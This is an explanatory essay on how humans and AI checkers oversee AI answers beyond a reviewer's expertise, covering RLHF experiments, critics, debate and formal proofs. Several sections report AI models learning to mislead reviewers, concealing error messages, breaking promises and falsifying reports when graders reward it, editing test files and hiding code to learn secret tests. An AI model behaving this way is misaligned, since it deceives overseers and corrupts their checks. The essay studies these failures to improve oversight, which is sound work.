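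An experiment on self-diagnosis in *What's the Difference?* (2026) provides some evidence that confirmation bias can be distinguished from deference. People became substantially more confident in their own diagnosis when an AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, their confidence barely fell, or they adopted the AI's view with about as much confidence as they had had in their own. The researchers argue that pure deference would have changed people's confidence by similar amounts in both directions, and they conclude that confirmation bias also played a role. However, the participants were reacting to an AI's advice, not researching it.

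Misleading sources could also explain Recchia's results, without any bias. The easiest pages to find may be misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A fair-minded person who read those pages would also become more confident in the wrong answer. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare people who saw GPT-4's wrong answers with people who researched the same questions without seeing them.

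The instructions may also have contributed. In the first wave, participants who ran out of ideas before the 20 minutes were up had to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer, which makes it easy to find confirmations that are true but irrelevant. The researchers dropped this rule for the second wave, and confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

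Research on false news suggests that searching online can help or harm, depending heavily on what people find. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments on people who searched online to decide whether a news story was true. According to a summary by Aslett and colleagues, searching made people about 20% more likely to believe false stories, mainly when the search engine gave them low-quality results. But *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching reduced false beliefs on average, whatever the searcher's goal. People outside a subject are badly placed to tell good results from bad ones.

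### Searching without seeing the AI's answer

In the extended paper, ten people also answered the same 48 questions using only web searches. They were right 73% of the time, as often as the people who had GPT-4's help, so searching can be informative even for questions about surgery or Lojban. The GPQA non-experts did far worse, but their questions were written to be hard to answer with a search engine.

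These ten people's scores also varied much more than those of the main participants. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of that group. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have moved people's accuracy closer to GPT-4's own, which would have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

Searching independently helps a reviewer in a way the accuracy figures don't show. Suppose she researches the 48 questions before seeing GPT-4's answers and gets 73% right, both on the questions GPT-4 got wrong and on the rest. She would then disagree with it on about nine of its 12 errors and about ten of its 36 correct answers. She couldn't tell which of these 19 answers were wrong, but a specialist who checked only those would find three-quarters of GPT-4's errors. If she reads GPT-4's answer first and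 lets it persuade her, her own score may be just as high, but most of those disagreements disappear.

This is probably too optimistic, because a question that fooled GPT-4 may also be harder to research. The group had only ten people, and the researchers did not assign them to it at random. Their scores varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The main participants recorded a first guess before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they had not yet done any research, and most of them had little to go on.

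Recchia and colleagues caution that their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They tested only simple aids, with an old model and two-choice questions. Most participants were outsiders to the subjects, and those with professional experience in law or medicine did not do detectably better overall. But that analysis pooled all four subjects, so the questions on surgery and Lojban could have masked a lawyer's advantage on contract questions.

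Searching could be more or less useful in real reviewing than in the experiment. A reviewer who knows that exactly one of two options is right can look for evidence for the other one, but the physician has only the 1% figure and no alternative to look up. On the other hand, she could ask a second AI system to help her search, which Recchia's participants were not allowed to do. That might turn up the right risk in seconds, but she would still need some way to decide between the two systems' answers.

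## How training on human approval leaves the errors reviewers cannot see

If the physician were rating answers for an AI developer, her mistake about the 1% figure would affect more than one patient, because the developer would train the model to give more answers like the ones she approved, including the wrong one.

### Filtering out the visible errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 700 right. Another 200 answers contain errors that reviewers notice, such as a dose ten times too large, and the last 100 contain errors they miss, such as the 1% figure. The reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors.

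Now suppose training removes only the answers reviewers reject. That leaves 800 answers, 700 right (87.5%) and 100 wrong (12.5%). The model has improved a lot, yet reviewers now catch none of its errors. Their false acceptance rate has risen from 33% to 100%, although they know as much as before.

Training on human approval can remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss, much as a spellchecker corrects "teh" but leaves "form" where the writer meant "from". The typing mistakes that remain all look like real words. Training can have this effect without any intent to deceive.

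In the earlier model of the reviewer, the distance d between right and wrong outputs shrinks both when she knows less about the subject and when training removes the errors that were easiest to see. A reviewer who used to reject one answer in five and now rejects none will trust the AI more. She should, because it is right more often, but it still makes mistakes.

A real model still has to answer the 200 questions it used to get visibly wrong, so the result depends on the answers it gives instead.

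| What replaces the visible errors | Right answers | Hidden errors | Answers reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only right answers | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Right answers and hidden errors, in the old ratio of 7 to 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Only hidden errors | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Approval rises from 80% to 100% in every row, so a developer who measured only approval could not tell the rows apart. In the first two rows, training has filtered out visible errors and the model is more accurate. In the last row, the model is no more accurate than before, and errors that reviewers would have caught now take a form they accept. People who argue that human feedback teaches models to persuade are describing something like the last row, which is a much stronger claim than that training filters out visible errors.

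Wrong answers that pass review can also harm models trained on them. *ContextRL* (2026) trained models on sets of 50,000 answers, up to 30% of which were wrong but had passed a grader. As that share rose, performance fell on most benchmarks, most clearly in mathematical reasoning. The grader was an AI model rather than a person.

### How a slight preference for hidden errors grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training on a fixed reward does to a model's answers. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor that depends on its reward r, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

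P(y after training) ∝ P(y before training) × e^(βr)

Here β is how hard the developer trains the model. If approved answers get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, the probabilities of right answers and hidden errors grow by the same factor. Their ratio stays at 7 to 1 however large β becomes, and the model ends up with the mix of answers shown in the middle row of the table above.

But reviewers may slightly prefer some answers with hidden errors to right answers. For instance, an answer that overstates its certainty might get a higher rating than a careful one, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive answers. The table below compares equal rewards with a case where answers with hidden errors get a reward of 1.2 and right answers get 1.

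| Training strength (β) | Right, equal rewards | Hidden errors, equal rewards | Right, hidden errors preferred | Hidden errors, when preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 78% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% | 78% | 20% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 49% | 51% |

With the small preference, training first makes the model more accurate, then makes it less accurate than it was at the start, while its average reward rises throughout. These numbers are invented, and developers keep β from growing without bound by limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point. But the example shows how the same training method can go from filtering out errors to persuading reviewers.

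A reviewer's own false beliefs can create this kind of preference. If the physician wrongly remembers reading that the risk is 1%, she will take the correct answer for a mistake and prefer the one that agrees with her. Training on her ratings would then make the model less likely to give the correct answer.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with people instead of telling the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of human ratings that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training AI to score well on models of such preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A developer can therefore release such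 a model by accident, even though flattery is easier to notice than a wrong number.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect depends on how consistently the model already answers a question. With light training and the same difference in reward, a model that contradicts a user's false belief half the time will shift about 25 times as much as one that contradicts it 99% of the time. So biased ratings should do the most damage on questions the model answered inconsistently before training. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and training moved the models in the direction the theory predicted.

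### An experiment on reading and programming

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training on human approval makes models better at fooling real people. It used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters and now long out of date. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

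The researchers built rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task, they tried one based on how people had judged similar arguments and another based on people's general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they watched people check programs and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

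They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training | Change in approval |
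|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on similar arguments | 41% | 65% | +6 points |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 47% | 70% | +9 points |
| Programming | 30% | 48% | +14 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Filtering would have raised it along with approval, as in the made-up example, where approval rose by 20 points and correctness by 17.5. The results therefore look more like persuasion than filtering. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't just reflect a change in which questions it failed.

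After training, the outputs had changed in ways that would make errors harder to catch. The reading model's arguments had sometimes begun by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. They became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of those in the benchmark. Its counterpart from before training had passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

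Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They also gave high confidence ratings to more of the wrong outputs, but the payment scheme discouraged them from saying they were unsure, so these ratings are at best a rough guide to their actual confidence.

These reviewers lacked time more than knowledge. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, and an experienced programmer can usually find more errors by testing for longer. The experiment is therefore evidence about errors that reviewers miss for any reason. Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it doesn't compare people who know a subject with people who don't.

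### The problems critics found in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later checked the code and found serious problems with how the models had learned the reading task. When they reran the experiment, hoping to build on it, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

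They traced this to missing information. The code cut off the stories so early that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was never given the story, so it could score an argument on how good it sounded but not on whether it was true. A model trained this way can't learn to be right more often, so the obvious way to earn a higher reward is to argue better for a guess.

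The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense solutions that reviewers found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward based on general preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%, falling slightly while the reward rose.

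The critics then cut the stories again but kept the new model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern still did not return. This makes the original result look fragile. It is also hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the missing information entirely caused the pattern, since the information was missing here too. They also counted a run as exploiting the reward only if accuracy fell. This excludes a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat, which is the kind that mainly worried Wen and colleagues.

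Most importantly, the critics did not repeat the human review with the corrected model's outputs, so its remaining errors (28% of its answers) could be easier or harder to spot than the errors it made before training. Filtering alone would tend to make them harder to spot.

Chandna and colleagues concede that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in released products trained on users' reactions. They call the risk plausible, especially for future models, and describe their own experimental evidence as partial. But they argue that the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, and that the reported increases are probably inflated.

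A December 2025 online version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because a person with little time can't check a long article either. They had not told the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They also point out that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on them in full.

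The first part of the reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't see the story. Hurried reviewers are a realistic problem, but having a model answer questions about a text it hasn't read is mostly a problem with the experiment. The original paper also described its training as standard and didn't mention either restriction.

The measurements with human reviewers still hold after the critique. People accepted more wrong outputs after training, even though they could consult the passage and the reward model could not. The critique also weakens the programming result less, because most of the problem descriptions were complete, although nobody has corrected that set-up and rerun the experiment to check. But the reading experiments don't show what standard RLHF does to a model that could have found the right answer.

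The flawed set-up is still relevant to the edge of a reviewer's knowledge, because the physician rating the answer on chromosome 21 is a bit like the reward model that never saw the story. If the AI model doesn't know the right risk either, her rating can only reward how the answer sounds. If the model does know the risk, training on other questions that she can check might still encourage it to be accurate here, as it was in the corrected experiment.

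### Rewarding claims that nobody checks

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what happens when the person giving approval can't see the facts. In its simulated online shop, an AI assistant helped customers choose products. Customers could see only the prices and had to ask the assistant about features such as 5G support on a phone. The paper compares small models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

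For one model, they recorded how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 88% | 98% |
| No information | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacks it | 12% | 68% |

The experiment had equal numbers of each case, so the assistant had grounds for about 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. Its internal probabilities stayed nearly as accurate, but its answers reflected them less often. When it had no information, its answers disclosed this in 10% of cases, down from 62%.

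The model already gave the honest answer most of the time. Instead of filtering out errors, training replaced that answer with one that customers liked better and could not check. However, the researchers had chosen a reward that favoured pleasing claims and ignored what happened after the purchase. Developers who train on ratings from people who have tried the product, or at least have its specifications, should get better results.

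*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through theory, with the example of an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. If a command fails, the log shows an error message and the person gives a low rating. But the agent can also send error messages where nobody will read them. If the person thinks such concealment is unlikely enough, training will favour it, because the person will assume that a log without errors means the installation succeeded.

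Suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. When a reviewer is too sceptical, training can favour an agent that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove it did the work. Even a reviewer who knows the software perfectly could make the same mistake, because the failure occurs when what they see differs from what happened.

### Models that track what their grader rewards

In the examples so far, a model could become more misleading without representing its reviewer, because training could make certain kinds of answer more common. A model that had learned to work out what its grader wants and aim for that might become even more misleading, because it could exploit a blind spot that it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training.

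*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency, which it calls reward-seeking, in o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to carry out its developers' intentions will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

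The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a coding task they could not finish without it.

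The researchers tested versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents about the grader, so most of the change came from the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on how often the early version fabricated a report, but a large effect on the late version.

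The preference also appeared where there was no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model favored the grader's preference more strongly than early ones did, while choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes an example in which someone asked a late version for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

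These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from the one OpenAI released. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The grader was automatic, and the researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would have caught the false reports. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes its grader rewards. If a model like this believed that its grader couldn't check chromosome risks, it would expect a convincing answer to be rewarded as much as a correct one.

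### What automatic checks change

When developers can replace human ratings with an automatic check, training can remove errors that reviewers would have approved. Suppose a check rejects all 200 visible errors in the first example and 90 of the 100 hidden ones. Of the 710 answers left, 700 (98.6%) are right. Human reviewers would still miss the ten remaining errors, compared with 100 without the check.

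Wen and colleagues tested this by retraining their models with correctness as the reward. A program had to pass every benchmark test for its problem, 34 on average. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had when the reward imitated human judgement. Reviewers' confidence in the programs also became better calibrated.

The original programming reward had also been automatic, based on two easy tests, so the thoroughness of a check matters more than whether a person or a computer does it. In the reading task, the reward for correctness depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it. The model chose the right answer more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and left many reviewers unsure. Training on correctness alone can therefore produce right answers that a reviewer has no good reason to accept.

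Models can also find ways to pass a check without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to write code that passed automatic tests. Both models had learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues also report that METR, which evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests.

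A flaw in an automatic check is usually easier to fix than a flaw in human judgement. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a test rewards wrong answers, someone has specified it badly. A developer can block access to the test files or add a missing case. If a reward based on human ratings favours wrong answers, it may accurately reflect what the raters preferred, and collecting more ratings from similar people won't help.

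Developers still depend on human ratings, or on AI graders that imitate them, for work such as legal memos, treatment plans and decisions about which research to pursue. A program can check only part of the work in many of these tasks. It can confirm that a court case exists and contains a quoted sentence, but someone has to judge whether the case supports the argument.

For tasks that still need judgement, developers can give the grader more reference information. In *ContextRL*, AI graders with more of this information caught more of the wrong answers that had previously passed. Hiring specialists as raters can also catch more errors, within the limits of what the specialists know. A genetic counsellor would reject the 1% figure, and a developer could then add the question to an answer key so that training penalised the same mistake automatically. This works only for questions that somebody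 can already answer.

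## Methods for checking work beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Some questions have no settled answer, and even when one exists, the reviewer may not have it. The physician needs a way to check the 1% figure without first becoming a geneticist. Her problem is a small case of scalable oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs.

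Most methods of scalable oversight give the reviewer an easier question than whether an answer is right. The physician may be unable to judge the 1% figure but able to judge a specific objection to it, or to follow a debate between two models about it. These methods fail if the reviewer can't answer the easier question either.

### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads an output and lists possible errors, so the reviewer doesn't have to find them or know what kind to look for. The physician's web search failed because she lacked that knowledge. If a critic had objected that the 1% figure belongs to a different cause of Down syndrome, she would have had something specific to look up, though she would still have had to decide whether the objection was right.

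A 2022 experiment by Saunders and others suggested that model-written critiques could help reviewers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw a model's critiques of text summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided, but adds that the tasks were fairly simple and needed no deep expertise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that Saunders also found larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise. Better models therefore don't automatically make review easier.

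Two years later, McAleese and others trained critics to review AI-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that these critics caught more bugs than unaided people and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, but Jain and colleagues note that the pair did no better overall than the critic alone.

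Most answers are usually right, so a critic's false alarms can outnumber the errors it catches. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and objects to 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. More than half of its objections are mistaken. If the physician can't judge the objections and rejects every answer that draws one, she accepts 830 answers, of which 20 are wrong. That cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.4%, but she also rejects 90 right answers and is now deferring to the critic instead of the first model. If she learns that most objections are mistaken and starts ignoring them, the error rate goes back to 10%.

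The largest recent test, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), used work at the edge of human knowledge. In it, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI systems. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 60% were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer.

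An author could probably use good AI criticisms to improve a paper. An editor from another field would have more trouble, because roughly one criticism in six was wrong. One of the main reasons was a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, which an outsider would struggle to notice. Even when two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time.

The rate of invented flaws also varies a lot between systems. In *PRISM* (2026), an AI reviewer called Reviewer2 found 64% of the known critical flaws in a set of papers, while individual human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported did not exist, compared with at least 16.2% for another system. *ConceptRM* (2026) describes how, in code review, junior developers may accept a confident but mistaken objection and senior ones lose time refuting it.

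### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI checker's work a person should see. Online workers judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this work. The main comparison used the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores, on which the checker's verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

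Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were the most accurate, at 73% compared with 69% for those who had no help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64%, compared with 62% unaided).

Also showing workers the checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers had warned everyone that the reasoning and verdicts could mislead.

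A quotation lets the reviewer compare one sentence with another, which she may be able to do well, while a verdict encourages her to agree. But evidence alone will help less when she can't interpret it. The physician could read an accurate quotation about chromosome rearrangements and still apply it to the wrong rearrangement.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Running several AI critics can catch more errors than running one, but it helps less if they all miss the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The three AI systems came from different companies, so changing supplier did not make the reviews independent. Together they covered 46% of the points that human reviewers raised, compared with 27% for one system alone. Some of the points they missed may not have been worth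 raising, but a human reviewer clearly still added something.

An AI critic may also overrate work like its own. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but tended to favour longer answers and their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that recent models still preferred their own output to better human work.

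A developer who uses the same model to write and grade answers could mistake this bias for quality. The physician can't detect it by asking the same model whether it is sure about the 1%. Asking a different model is better, but the overlap between AI reviewers limits how much its agreement should reassure her.

### Why a true claim should be easier to defend

A critic's objections go unchallenged unless someone can answer them. In **debate**, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which argument withstood the other side's criticism. The judge doesn't need to know the answer or find the flaws herself.

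In a debate between two models, the hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Suppose one model argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 steps, starting from true facts. At least one step must be wrong. If the opposing model knows which one, it can point it out, and the judge only has to check that step. If the argument is sound, the opponent can only attack it by claiming that a correct step is wrong, and the judge can check that too. If this works reliably, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth.

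Debate depends on the opponent finding the bad step and the judge being able to check it. In a long argument, the flaw may be too well hidden for either of them to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. In the physician's case, the dispute might come down to how often a certain kind of egg cell forms, and she would not know which model was right.

The reasons for a correct answer may also be hard to put into words. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that must defend its guess about the next word in a document. It may have picked the most likely word based on thousands of faint patterns that it can't explain. If another word is easier to argue for, training by debate could push the model to choose it. The same could happen wherever a model recognises patterns better than it can explain them, as it might when reading a scan.

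### Trials of debate with human judges

The first encouraging results for debate came from questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Michael and others (2023) and Khan and others (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges were more accurate with debate. In Michael's experiment, many mistakes in consultancy came from advisers obscuring evidence that an opponent could have quoted. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing text that judges could not see.

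In both experiments, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. If a model picks the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90% in open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it picked, but only 50% when researchers assign its side by a coin toss. A debate that brings judges to 80% accuracy would then beat assigned consultancy by 30 percentage points but fall 10 points short of open consultancy.

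Assigned consultancy is still worth testing, because it shows what happens when the adviser can't be trusted. A judge who always agreed with a model that was lying would score zero. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. But to find out whether debate improves on simply accepting the model's answers, a developer has to compare it with open consultancy. When Recchia and colleagues published their search experiments, they knew of no public test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

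In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological topics that few people would know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. In the debate condition, each participant read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing opposite sides.

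| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One adviser, assigned a side | 51% | 49% |

Debate improved judges' answers by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.028). But the percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate condition, so their true accuracy afterwards could be from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the accuracy expected from guessing. They also started with lower accuracy than the group with one adviser, which left them more room to improve.

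In the same study, Carro and colleagues also put the questions to five commercial models without a debate, and the models were right 85% to 93% of the time. A participant who deferred to any of them by copying its answers would probably have done much better than the average debate judge, but deference only works while the models are honest.

Combining judges' votes helped. When several people had read the same debate, their majority vote was right 63% of the time, up from 43% before the debate. Confident judges were also right more often. Of all the people who had read a debate, alone or in a group, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to someone else.

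Jain and colleagues report the closest thing to a counterexample. Workers who saw only quotations did significantly better than workers who saw the AI's verdict and confidence, a setup similar to open consultancy. However, the AI was a specialised fact-checker, and the sentences were chosen because it was unsure of them. The experiment also tested a short form of debate, in which workers read one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This didn't help when the checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored it.

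Elasky and colleagues tested whether adding a critic helps weaker AI judges evaluate stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, called open consultancy, one model proposed a solution and argued for it. In other runs, a critic also said whether it agreed. In three of the five pairings of model and judge, adding the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting correct answers roughly unchanged. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

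A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A developer might get most of what debate offers from one good critic, at lower cost. Conflict may also be unnecessary. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak AI judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when two models worked together to resolve a disagreement than when they debated it. People may respond differently, since in Carro's trial, debate improved human judges' answers but mostly failed to help AI judges.

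### Rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason

Suppose the physician rejects the 1% figure because she believes that Down syndrome never runs in families. This would count as a success in an experiment because she rejected a wrong answer, but she would have rejected the correct figure for the same reason.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know where the error is, not just that there is one. The published version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains sets of right and wrong solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. For most of the wrong solutions, experts recorded which step fails or what the mistake is. A critic, debater or human judge has to find that mistake to get full credit.

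Identifying the actual error is a much harder test. On medical questions chosen because AI models tended to get them wrong, one clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed answers, while the best AI model, OpenAI's o3, did so in 80%. The clinician worked alone, whereas several clinicians had contributed to the answer key. The hardest set contained arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these and a human expert in 26%, partly because experts often disagreed about what the flaw was. An AI model judged whether each description of a flaw matched the experts' own, which adds some error.

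A judge using a debate or a critic may reject wrong answers because they sound hesitant, but this works only until a model stops sounding hesitant. A judge who finds the faulty step has a better chance of catching the same mistake in a more polished answer.

An AI critic can also find an error and still approve the work. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI models reviewed proposed software fixes, some of which were plausible but wrong. At one setting, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, accepted 28 wrong fixes, but it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Someone who read its comments as well as its verdicts could have caught those 16.

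### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, a reviewer doesn't have to judge the argument because a computer can check it. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, so an invalid step would fail the computer's check however fluent it seemed.

When a proof is written in Lean, the reviewer no longer needs to understand it, trust its author or recognise a clever mistake. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks that remained. Dozens of people compiled the code to confirm that it built without errors. Several independent programs, written in different languages, checked the resulting proof, so a bug in one of them was unlikely to matter. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the official statement of the hypothesis.

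That left the statement itself to check. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where this function equals zero. Some of these zeros are well understood and are called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. A formal version has to exclude only the trivial zeros.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, and therefore that the theorem is true, but a badly written theorem can be true without establishing much. For example, someone trying to state the Riemann hypothesis could write a theorem that covers only zeros of the zeta function with a real part greater than 1. No such zeros exist, so the theorem would be true, and the computer would accept its proof without any sign that it was unrelated to the hypothesis. Only a person who knows what the hypothesis means can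 rule out this error.

In this case, they had a good deal of help. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody could have tailored it to fit this proof. Alpöge also proved a more general result about related functions, for which the release supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all of them clause by clause and finds that changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in two of them would let in genuine zeros that are not on the line. The statements total twenty-odd lines, which a specialist can read in an afternoon.

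The reviewer therefore had to check about twenty lines instead of 17 million, though those twenty still required expertise. Few kinds of work can be reduced this way. A geneticist could write the calculation behind the physician's question as a formula, and a computer could confirm the arithmetic. But a computer could not confirm from the formula alone that the starting figures were accurate or applied to this patient's rearrangement, and the 1% error might lie there. Legal memos and treatment plans don't even have a formal statement to start from.

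### Finding a reviewer's boundary with known errors

All of these methods work better if someone knows which questions a reviewer can handle. Her own sense of this is an imperfect guide, but an organisation can measure her ability by adding answers that contain known errors to her ordinary work, without telling her which they are, and recording how many she catches in each subject.

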